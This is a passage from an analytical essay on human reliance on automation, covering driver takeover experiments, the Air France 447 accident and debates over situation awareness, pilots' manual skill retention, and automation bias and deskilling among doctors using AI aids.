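The experiment by Gold and colleagues shows why looking at the road is not enough. Thirty-two drivers did a task on a screen while a simulated car drove itself at 120 kilometres per hour. Six seconds before reaching a possible danger, the car prompted them to monitor the situation, without requiring them to take over. Two seconds later, either a person walked into the lane from in front of a broken-down car or a compressor rolled out of roadworks.

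Drivers in the automated group who intervened did so an average of 2.11 seconds after that moment, compared with 1.70 seconds for a separate group of 16 who had driven manually. The automated group failed to intervene 10 out of 33 times when they were only watching and 2 out of 20 times when they also had their hands on the wheel, though the difference between those rates could be due to chance (p = .087). The manual drivers intervened every time.

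Some drivers may have done nothing because they were poorly aware of the situation, since two seconds is little time to understand a scene. But Gold and colleagues report that some drivers expected the automation to deal with the danger. Those drivers may have understood the road and been wrong only about the car. In Endsley's terms, they would have been aware of the situation but not of the automation. Their mistake could equally be called too much trust, and the experiment doesn't show which description is right.

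In seven of 32 cases, manual drivers had moved away from the hazard before it became critical, and Gold and colleagues left these out of the comparison. This was sensible for measuring reaction times, but it removed the clearest examples of drivers anticipating the hazard, so the real advantage of driving manually was probably larger than 0.4 seconds.

### Recent experiments and failures without warning

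The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a larger and more recent simulator experiment on the Automated Lane Keeping System, the first self-driving system approved under the UK's guidelines. The system requires the driver to take over within ten seconds of a request. Ninety-seven people each went through eight trials. In each trial, they watched a film, played Tetris on a phone, read a magazine, drank water or did another activity until the car requested a takeover. They then had to slow down for roadworks or speed up as congestion cleared.

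Some participants took longer than ten seconds to take over, partly because they put things away carefully, for example by putting the lid back on a pen. People with phones often took over quickly, but many kept using them as they began to drive. This seems to contradict the finding by Zhang and colleagues that a handheld device delays takeover by more than a second, but these participants probably saved time by not fully putting the phone aside. A quick takeover could therefore mean that someone had put the activity aside easily, as magazine readers did, or that they had not put it aside at all.

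Participants in the Department for Transport's experiment rarely checked their mirrors after a request to take over, and looked mainly at the road and the speedometer. That may have been reasonable, because both scenarios required them to change speed but not lane. *Understanding drivers' situation awareness in highly automated driving* (2025) reports that drivers given little time looked mostly through the front window, while drivers given more time also looked elsewhere. But participants in the Department for Transport's experiment had up to 30 seconds, so extra time evidently does not guarantee that drivers will look around.

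All of this assumes that the car issues a takeover request. If the automation fails silently, the driver has to notice the failure herself, and missing it is an omission error. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times collected by Zhang and colleagues came from conditions without a request. In comparisons within the same study, a request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster. Drivers without a request were faster in the overall averages, at 2.40 seconds compared with 2.75, but those averages combine results from different studies.

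The comparison within studies is more reliable than the raw average, because conditions without a takeover request were much more common at Level 2, where drivers are already supposed to be watching the road. The raw average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a Level 3 car failed silently while its driver was reading. It also excludes drivers who never noticed that they needed to take over.

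Sudden failures are hard to handle even when the driver knows about them. In *Tunneled In* (2017), the automation failed abruptly for 30 people 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a curve, and those busy with another task needed more time to return to manual control.

There is little experimental evidence on cars now on the road. Only five of the 129 pooled studies used a real car, and the Department for Transport's participants drove simulators. People may respond more slowly in a simulator because they are in no danger, or faster because they know an experimenter will soon give them something to do. The direction of an effect, such as the delay from a handheld device, is more likely to hold in real cars than its exact size.

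A single legal time limit also doesn't account for how much takeover times vary. In *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) develops warning times that depend on the driver and the situation. These could help when the system's limit is predictable well in advance, for instance at the end of a mapped road, but they can't lengthen the warning for an obstacle that the car's sensors have only just detected.

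### Displays that help with the decision

The car might supply the information a driver cannot gather in time. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 25 drivers in a simulator. The car approached a slow vehicle at 110 kilometres per hour and asked the driver to take over 12 seconds before it would have hit the vehicle. Faster cars were coming up in the left lane, either far enough back for the driver to overtake safely or so close that she had to brake.

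The researchers compared four versions of the request. All of them vibrated the seat, and three also projected something onto the view of the road:

| Display | What it adds |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Sphere | Highlights the slow vehicle |
| Carpet | Shows whether the left lane is free |
| Arrow | Recommends overtaking or braking |

None of the displays significantly changed how quickly drivers first reacted. Eriksson and colleagues had expected this, because they regard grabbing the wheel as nearly automatic. But the carpet and the arrow helped drivers choose correctly between braking and changing lanes, a benefit that first reaction times alone would not have shown.

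The result fits Lu and colleagues' findings. The right choice depended on how far back the other cars were and how fast they were gaining, both of which people are slow to learn. The sphere drew attention to the vehicle in front, which drivers were unlikely to miss anyway.

The carpet plausibly works by improving awareness, since it shows the driver something about the traffic and leaves the decision to her. The arrow would improve her decisions even if she understood nothing about the traffic, so better decisions with the arrow are not evidence of better awareness. If the car's sensors miss a motorcycle in the left lane, a driver who follows a green arrow without looking makes a commission error at motorway speed. The carpet has some of the same risk, because it too can wrongly show the lane as free.

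The help drivers need may also depend on their experience. Xie and Yuan, in *The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design*, conclude that displays for experienced drivers should focus on helping them perceive and understand the scene, presumably because these drivers can work out the rest themselves.

### Does better awareness lead to a better manoeuvre?

If the situation-awareness explanation is right, drivers who know more about the traffic when they take over should drive better. Evidence for this is limited because many experimenters measured only awareness or only driving. In their 2017 experiment, Lu and colleagues measured knowledge of the traffic without asking anyone to drive. Zhang and colleagues pooled response times, which can be short even when awareness is poor.

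In the most direct test among these studies, how accurately people could rebuild a traffic scene was only weakly correlated with whether they chose the right action. For *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) showed 32 people clips of 1 to 20 seconds, some of which contained an impending crash.

This counts against the idea that a driver needs a good overall picture of the traffic to decide well. It is weaker evidence against the idea that she needs to know the few facts on which the decision depends. If a stationary car is blocking her lane, a driver who has noticed it and the empty lane to her left can choose correctly even if she misplaces every other car. To test the second idea, researchers would have to score only the relevant facts, and choose them before seeing the results. Otherwise they could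 always explain a weak correlation by saying that they had asked about the wrong cars.

The Department for Transport's researchers also found no significant effect of any particular activity on how far cars strayed from their lanes. Lane-keeping may be a poor measure of lost awareness, since a driver can steer straight without knowing that the speed limit has changed. The researchers treated a suitable change of speed as a sign that the driver had understood why the car had requested a takeover. That is a reasonable guess about one driver, but it can't be used to show that awareness improves driving, because the awareness was itself inferred from the driving.

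## Air France 447 and the dispute over situation awareness as a cause

In an experiment, researchers can stop the simulation and ask people what they know. Accident investigators have only wreckage and recordings, so they can easily infer poor awareness from a crash and then use it to explain the crash. Air France flight 447 is a good test of whether they can avoid this circular reasoning, because its recorders preserved both what the pilots said and how they moved the controls.

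On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, published its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* in 2012. The captain had gone to rest eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The co-pilot who was flying had 2,936 hours of experience, and the one monitoring the flight had 6,547.

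### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure the air pressure its computers use to calculate airspeed. The table lists the main events.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, and automatic thrust follows |
| 5 to 8 s | The stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
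| 11 s | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 1 min | All three speed displays are correct and agree |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops a few seconds later |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

In the first seconds, the crew could perceive the autopilot alarm and a roll to the right that reached 8 degrees within two seconds. BEA concluded that the alarm alerted them, rather than the false speed readings, which were much less conspicuous. Understanding the situation meant realizing that only the speed readings had failed, but no message on the screens identified that fault. If the crew had understood this, they could have projected that little would happen. When the investigators simulated the flight without the flying pilot's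 inputs, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left but its pitch and altitude hardly changed.

Instead, he raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The displays still showed the pitch and the climb. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The flying pilot agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. So at least one pilot had the basic facts (Level 1), and both had accepted that the aircraft should descend.

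Level 3 required them to see what the climb would cost. At this height a fast climb uses up speed, because the engines have little power to spare. Suppose the engines exactly balance the drag, and take the aircraft's true speed as about 240 metres per second. After a climb of 3,000 feet (about 910 metres), its speed would be

√(240² − 2 × 9.8 × 910) ≈ 200 metres per second

That is a loss of about a sixth, and the real loss was greater because drag increased and thrust was too low at first. The recommended maximum altitude was about 37,500 feet, and the pilot flying had told his colleague about ten minutes earlier that they could not climb much. He evidently knew the limit, but the aircraft still reached 38,000 feet. We can't tell from the recordings whether he forgot the limit, did not realize how far he had climbed or was thinking about something else.

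A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep, and the remedy is to lower the nose. An A330's computers normally prevent stalls, but after the speed readings failed they switched to a backup mode, alternate law, which lacks that protection. When the continuous stall warning began, a synthetic voice repeated "stall", and about two seconds later the aircraft started to shake. Neither pilot mentioned the voice or the shaking. The flying pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose.

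There are at least two ways to describe this failure in Endsley's terms. The pilots may not have taken in the warning, which would be a Level 1 failure. An altitude alert had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and BEA could not rule out that it had masked the spoken warning. Or they may have heard the warning and thought it was false, which would be a Level 2 failure. The warning had already sounded twice and stopped, and their training had associated shaking with flying too fast as well as with stalling. The flying pilot later said he had the impression of too much speed, and he reduced the thrust to idle. But he also used full thrust, which was part of the response to a stall that pilots learned at low altitude, so his actions fitted both an overspeed and a stall.

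Soon after the captain returned, the stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the stall was now much deeper. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the flying pilot reacted by raising the nose, which silenced it. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall.

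When the captain returned to the cockpit, the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, near the altitude at which he had left it, but it was falling at 10,000 feet per minute. He had not seen the climb, and his colleagues told him that they had lost control and did not understand why. By then the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees. BEA thought that only a very determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered the aircraft. If so, the first minute and a half, before he returned, matters most, and his confusion probably made little difference.

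The theory requires that automation had weakened the pilots' awareness before the autopilot disconnected, and evidence of this is harder to find. They had been discussing the temperature, the turbulence and the maximum altitude, and had altered course around a storm two minutes earlier. They had not discussed the risk of ice blocking the probes, and they may have missed that automatic thrust had just reduced power. But most of what they failed to understand happened after the autopilot disconnected. The recordings are better evidence that the pilots failed to understand a new situation than that they had gradually lost track of the old one.

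### Practice, startle and the displays

BEA examined 13 earlier flights on which an A330 or A340 lost reliable speed readings in cruise, as Air France 447 did. None of the recordings or accounts showed a crew applying the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews did not identify the fault. Yet the crews kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents.

A poor understanding of the fault does not explain the crash by itself, since several of these crews also understood it poorly and landed safely. Flight 447 differed from the other flights in its large and lasting nose-up input. The investigators chose flights for which they had crew reports, so every crew in the sample had survived. The comparison therefore shows that a crew could get through the fault without diagnosing it, but not how often crews would do so.

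Startle is a convincing explanation of the first few seconds. The flying pilot had been worried about the storms, it was night, and an alarm interrupted a quiet phase of the flight. In 2003, the probes on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM also iced up. Its pilots also pulled back hard, one of them as far as the control would go, and the nose reached 13 degrees. But when the stall warning sounded, they pushed forward strongly, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

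So a similar shock produced a similar first reaction but a very different second one. BEA likewise found the flying pilot's initial input fairly easy to understand, but not why he persisted with it. Startle could still have contributed by leaving him less able to think, though that seems hard to test from the recordings.

Lack of practice may explain both his rough handling and his response to the warning. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the aircraft has much less margin before it stalls. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous months, but without the many fault messages that appeared on flight 447. Strictly speaking, the co-pilots had not lost the skill of flying by hand at 35,000 feet, because they had never been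 taught it.

The displays gave the pilots a wrong recommendation as well as too little information. The flight director, a set of bars on the main display that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared several times. From 42 seconds after the disconnection, the bars called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. BEA considered it likely that the flying pilot tried to follow them. If he did, he made a commission error, since the stall warning contradicted them. Following the bars can't explain how the climb began, because they were absent for most of the first 12 seconds, but it might explain why he did not respond to the warning as the TAM pilots had.

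These explanations overlap with situation awareness, because a confusing display may cause an accident by making the pilot misunderstand the situation. Alternatively, a pilot may follow the flight director bars out of habit, or pull back by reflex, regardless of what he understands. Both probably happened on Flight 447, but the evidence for a reflex is strongest at the beginning, and for misunderstanding after the continuous stall warning started.

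### Which flying skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, studied how automation affects pilots' skills by testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying experience. A second pilot, working with the experimenters, carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

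Casner and colleagues distinguished hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, from cognitive skills, such as keeping track of position, remembering what comes next and recognizing faults. In a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, pilots who had stopped flying for four months kept most of the hand-eye skills they had learned well but lost much of the cognitive ones. Airline pilots keep flying, but automation might have a similar effect if it does the work for them.

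In the hand-eye test, the pilots flew set routes with different amounts of automated help. They mostly did well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 10 per cent of occasions when flying by hand and 2 per cent with the autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had the most difficulty when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and two of 32 in the other.

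The 16 pilots then had to navigate without the computer that normally follows the route for them. Nearly all could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a beacon. But four did not set the right course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error.

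An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time with the navigation computer, compared with 5 per cent without it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56).

The last part of the experiment resembled flight 447. The experimenters made every airspeed display wrong in the same way and disabled the system that would normally have announced the fault.

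| | Pilots out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 15 |
| Came close enough to a stall to trigger the warning | 15 |
| Lowered the nose at the first warning | 14 |
| Increased thrust at the first warning | 5 |

Half the pilots triggered no more than two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, but the others triggered between four and 13. Experienced pilots therefore quite commonly approach a stall when all their speed readings are wrong. But nearly all of these pilots lowered the nose when the warning came, whereas the pilot of flight 447 raised it. They had the advantage of a stick shaker, which vibrated the control column, while the A330's warning depended on sound. They were also flying at much lower altitude.

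The number of stall warnings correlated with mind-wandering during the session (r = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who let their thoughts drift while the automation works lose the ability to sort out unusual events. With 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The correlation could also arise because pilots who find it hard to concentrate were always worse at diagnosing faults.

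A more basic problem is that the experimenters did not test the same pilots before they began using automation or compare them with pilots who had used less of it. The pilots said they had once trained extensively in radio navigation but no longer practised it, so fading skill is a reasonable explanation for the navigation errors. It is less convincing for the trouble with airspeed, because pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others, and perhaps few of them had ever learned to handle this fault well.

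This study also makes it harder to treat lost skill and lost awareness as competing explanations. Casner told Inside Science that pilots without the automation have to build a picture of where they are and keep updating it. The skill that seems to fade most is therefore maintaining situation awareness. A pilot who lacks this skill may know exactly what is happening while the automation works, because he can see it on the map display, and become confused only when he has to work it out himself. Measuring his awareness before the automation fails would not reveal the weakness.

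### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain anything?

Flight 447 makes it possible to examine a long-running dispute about situation awareness using a concrete case. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that researchers in the field rely on everyday ideas that only look like scientific explanations. Their main example is complacency, but they make similar objections to "loss of situation awareness". They object that it puts a new label on the outcome, that nobody can prove it false, and that it judges crews by what investigators found out later. (The same two researchers later wrote *The ironies of human factors*.)

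Critics who call "loss of situation awareness" a relabelling are largely right about how people use the phrase. Saying that the crew of flight 447 lost situation awareness adds nothing to saying that they did not realize they were stalling. BEA did not use the phrase in its list of causes, but it did describe a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation", which is no more informative. The useful part of the investigation is the detail, such as the missing message about the speeds, the flight director bars that indicated a climb and the stall warning that stopped below 60 knots. An airline or manufacturer can change each of these.

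Endsley's levels can help investigators ask whether the pilots did not take in the stall warning or heard it but did not believe it. A more conspicuous warning should help with the first problem, while the second calls for better training and fewer warnings that seem false. Investigators could not tell from the recordings which had happened. BEA recommended more training for stalls at high altitude and saw a need for a visual signal to support the voice warning, which is sensible when either explanation may be right.

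An internal Air France review of earlier accidents and incidents found that situation awareness, decision-making and teamwork could not be separated as causes. This supports the critics in one respect, because if reviewers can't tell poor awareness from a poor decision, classifying an event as one or the other explains little. But it may only mean that incident reports contain too little information. In the second space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, one participant correctly reported every reading that contradicted a wrong diagnosis but still followed it, so awareness and decision-making can be separated when somebody asks at the right time.

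The objection that the explanation cannot be proved false is too strong for this accident, because the cockpit recording could have provided evidence against it. If the flying pilot had said that the aircraft was stalling and that he had to lower the nose, while he continued to raise it, that would have counted heavily against poor awareness as the cause. Instead, he said that they had too much speed, which counts in favour of the explanation. This evidence is independent of the crash, because he could have said the same thing on a flight that landed safely.

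The cockpit recording is thin evidence of what the pilots understood. They spoke in short fragments under great stress, and they may have known things that they didn't say. They didn't mention the stall warning, which could mean that they didn't hear it, didn't believe it or were too busy to talk about it. If that silence counts as proof of lost awareness, the explanation can be made to fit almost any recording.

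The psychologist John Flach had warned in 1995 that explanations of this kind easily become circular, a weakness that the pooled analysis by Onnasch and colleagues shared. For flight 447, circularity is hardest to avoid in explaining the climb. The only evidence that the flying pilot did not know how high he was going is that he kept climbing even though he had agreed with his colleague that they should descend.

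The charge of hindsight is also partly justified. We know that the speed readings were wrong for about a minute and then correct, but the pilots could not know when, or whether, they could trust them again. Anyone who lists the cues a crew missed already knows which ones mattered, and leaves out dozens of others that competed for the crew's attention but turned out to be irrelevant.

BEA dealt with hindsight fairly well by asking whether another crew would have reacted the same way. For the two brief stall warnings, the answer was mostly yes, since nearly all the crews who heard such a warning on similar flights had found it surprising and irrelevant. This weakens the judgement that these pilots should have known, because pilots in their position usually don't. The comparison works less well for the continuous warning, because those other crews never entered a sustained stall.

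Dekker has since made the moral side of the argument explicit, objecting that investigators and courts now accuse pilots and other operators of losing their situation awareness. This is a good reason to be careful with the phrase, but its misuse isn't evidence that awareness has no effect on performance.

### Whether measured awareness predicts performance

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) and Endsley (2015) replied to these criticisms. They argue that researchers measure awareness separately from performance, with techniques such as SAGAT, and that the scores predict how well people perform. If they are right, Flach's charge of circular reasoning does not apply to the experiments.

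This answers the charge that awareness is only a name for the outcome, but awareness predicts performance only some of the time. Poorer awareness was associated with slower responses in the experiments by Endsley and Kiris and by Sethumadhavan, whereas awareness poorly predicted recovery in the task with the moving boxes and drivers' choices in the video clips of Lu, Happee and de Winter. SAGAT scores are a real measurement, but whether they predict performance seems to depend a lot on whether the questions cover what the person needs to know.

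It also helps to be clear about how much a prediction says about one person. If awareness and performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, then among people with above-average awareness,

share who perform above average = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

At a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, 60 per cent of people with above-average awareness would also perform above average. At 0.6, 70 per cent would. Correlations of this size would be useful when choosing between two cockpit designs. But at 0.3, four in ten people with above-average awareness would still perform below average, so an investigator could not conclude from a poor performance that awareness must have been poor.

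There is no situation awareness score for the crew of flight 447, so the defenders' reply does not support claims about them. Experiments can show that poor awareness can cause accidents, but any judgment that it caused this one has to rest on the pilots' words and actions and is therefore uncertain.

Researchers could better test the awareness explanation by giving A330 crews the same failure in a simulator and freezing it 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnects, just before the continuous stall warning. They could ask whether the aircraft is climbing, which protections are still working and how near it is to a stall. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that crews' recoveries would vary enough to compare once the simulation resumed. If crews who answered correctly recovered no better than the rest, that would count against the awareness explanation. Other crews should fly the same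 scenario without a freeze, because the questions might prompt a pilot to think about stalling.

### Awareness spread across people and instruments

In 2016, Salmon, Walker and Stanton proposed a different reading of the accident. In their theory of distributed situation awareness, the information needed to do a job is spread across people and equipment, and each part must pass on what the others need. They argue that the whole system of crew and instruments lost awareness on flight 447, and that it is a mistake to locate the loss in the pilots' minds.

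Several of the investigators' findings fit this account. The flight-control computers had a check designed to detect blocked Pitot probes, and it worked, but the screens showed only the consequences, such as the change to alternate law, so the pilots had to guess the cause. The pilots also could not easily see how each other's control sticks were moving, so the monitoring pilot may not have known that his colleague was still raising the nose. When the captain returned, neither pilot could tell him what had happened.

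This approach is more practical than blaming a pilot's awareness because it directs attention to the points where information should have been passed on. It also relies less on hindsight, since a designer can check whether a message reaches the crew without deciding what the crew should have realized.

It has more difficulty explaining why this flight crashed. The crews of the 13 earlier flights had similar aircraft, faced the same kind of fault and also failed to apply the procedure, yet they stayed in control. Something about the people, or how they worked together that night, must have made a difference. Salmon, Walker and Stanton can include the pilots' actions in their system, but an account that includes everything is no easier to prove false than the one Dekker and Hollnagel criticized. Saying that a cockpit "lost awareness" also risks merely relabelling the outcome, just as it does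 when said of a pilot.

One testable prediction of the theory is that adding a message that the airspeeds are unreliable should prevent most of the harm if the break between the computers and the crew was decisive. Researchers could have some crews fly the scenario with that message and others without it. A large improvement with the message would support Salmon, Walker and Stanton. If crews read the message, named the fault correctly and still pulled the nose up, the better remedy would be practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

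## AI aids in medicine: wrong advice, and work after the aid is removed

Doctors use AI systems that mark suspicious spots on scans, grade images and suggest diagnoses. The pilots of flight 447 had to handle wrong advice and unaided work at the same time, but a clinic can use an AI system one day and switch it off the next, so researchers can study the two separately.

### Wrong marks and wrong categories

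In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how likely a finding is to be cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram, and 12 of 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar experiment on brain scans. Nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked harmless anatomy as an aneurysm. Readers who followed a false mark or a wrong category made a commission error.

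| Experience | Mammograms: correct category when the AI was right | Mammograms: correct category when the AI was wrong | Brain scans with a false mark: rated unremarkable without AI | The same scans: rated unremarkable with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Their accuracy was 36 percentage points higher when the suggestion was right. That gap combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI. The two sets of mammograms may also have differed in difficulty.

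The aneurysm experiment includes the missing baseline, and the false marks clearly misled the inexperienced readers. The evidence that experts are immune is weaker, because each group had only three readers.

A study of 223 health professionals also had a baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the level without advice. (The factor of ten presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10 per cent can't rise tenfold.)

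### Errors the doctor would have made anyway

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors reading breast images, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. However, a doctor can give the same wrong answer without having been influenced by the AI.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of the 120. In 81 of those 93 cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 the pathologist changed from right to wrong. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it, giving a rate of 78 per cent.

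Twelve in 5,264 is 0.2 per cent, which makes the danger look negligible. The more informative figure is how often wrong advice won against a pathologist who would otherwise have been right. At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses can have been right without the AI: the 12 that changed and the 27 in which the pathologist did not match the model. So the wrong prediction prevailed in at least

12 / 39 ≈ 31 per cent

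of the cases where it could do harm. A few of the 12 may be ordinary changes of mind between two readings, since pathologists also went from right to wrong in 20 cases without adopting a wrong prediction.

Pathologists working alone were wrong on at least two thirds of the cases the model got wrong. This also undermines an assumption behind the earlier estimates of how reliable an aid must be, that people find the aid's failures no harder than other cases. The model could do little extra harm on the cases it got wrong, but the pathologists were also a poor safeguard against its errors.

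### Wrong advice from a language model

In Qazi, Ali and colleagues' *Trust or Verify* (2025), 44 physicians worked through six invented patient cases and could consult GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive either error-free advice or advice with serious errors inserted. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent consulted the model, and that those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

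Consulting the model was optional, so the difference between the groups probably understates the effect on those who read the advice. If advice affected only the 70 per cent who consulted the model, the effect on them was about 1.4 times the average (1 / 0.7). Both groups could get advice, so this trial, like the one on mammograms, can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of correct advice.

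All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, so this training does not prevent commission errors. It may still reduce them, as explaining the two types of error did in the flight simulator. Testing that would require a group of untrained physicians.

### When the AI marks nothing

An image-reading system can also miss a cancer. If it leaves the image unmarked, the radiologist risks an omission error. If it displays "no cancer", she risks what is strictly a commission error. The distinction matters less here than in a control room, because the radiologist knows that the system has just processed the image and can easily take the absence of marks to mean that there is no cancer.

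According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the share of cancers that the median reader detected fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI gave a false-negative suggestion. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This is direct evidence of the link between automation and attention, which most older experiments had to infer. However, missing the cancers could partly explain the shorter gazes, since people look longer at a spot once they suspect it.

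Withholding an AI's predictions when they are uncertain might prevent wrong advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this. On cases the AI got wrong, clinicians were 63 per cent accurate alone and 53 per cent accurate with its predictions. Their accuracy recovered to 62 per cent when the system withheld some predictions.

But the clinicians also missed more diagnoses. Since their accuracy barely changed, they must have made fewer false alarms. They seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient was healthy, although it meant only that the system had abstained. Withholding unreliable advice can therefore turn commission errors into omission errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on the disease, since missing a case of sepsis, for example, is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test.

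Previous experience with AI did not help clinicians when its predictions were wrong. Accuracy fell from 64 to 55 per cent among those who had used AI before and from 65 to 55 per cent among those who had not.

### Doctors who had the right answer first

Most of these studies can't show whether a doctor who followed wrong advice had understood the image. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes closer, because the researchers knew what each expert had concluded before seeing the AI's estimate. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, and the important threshold was 25 per cent. In 560 assisted assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and incorrectly in 38.

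The study's 7 per cent rate of automation bias comes from the 38 wrong switches. Time pressure did not change how often wrong switches occurred, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. This suggests that a lack of time to look did not cause the switches, since hurried experts should otherwise have made more of them.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes "weak" automation bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a "strong" form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. In the second space-capsule experiment, only one of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis clearly showed the strong form. The 38 switches look more like the strong form, since each expert had examined the sample and placed it on the correct side.

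This counts against lost awareness as a complete explanation of commission errors, but less than it might seem. A flow gauge gives a definite reading, whereas an expert who estimates 28 per cent tumour cells may be quite unsure that the true figure exceeds 25. If the AI estimates 20 and is usually more accurate than the expert, it is sensible for the expert to move towards that figure. The expert understood the sample correctly but had little confidence in that understanding, and a SAGAT question with right and wrong answers would not measure that confidence.

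People can also rely too much on automation when no other task competes for their attention. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found this automation bias in medical work with no second task, such as detecting cancer on images. A radiologist can still distribute her attention badly within one image, however.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether regular use of AI makes doctors worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to examine the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

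Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021, and it then turned on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the system in place, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists averaged 27.6 years of experience.

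| | Before AI | After, on AI-off days | After, on AI-on days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma or cancer | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of detection were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89).

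The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. So the doctors may have missed mainly smaller growths, though advanced adenomas were too rare for a reliable comparison.

The last column of the table does not fit well with the claim that the doctors had merely become dependent on the aid. If they had, they should have found adenomas at least as often with the aid as they did before it was introduced. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent, although 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Something that affected every examination, such as a heavier workload or different patients, would produce this pattern. AI could also have produced it by making the doctors less careful every day and only partly compensating for this when it was on. The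 fall is itself uncertain, since the adjusted odds ratio of 0.80 has an interval of 0.63 to 1.02, which includes no change.

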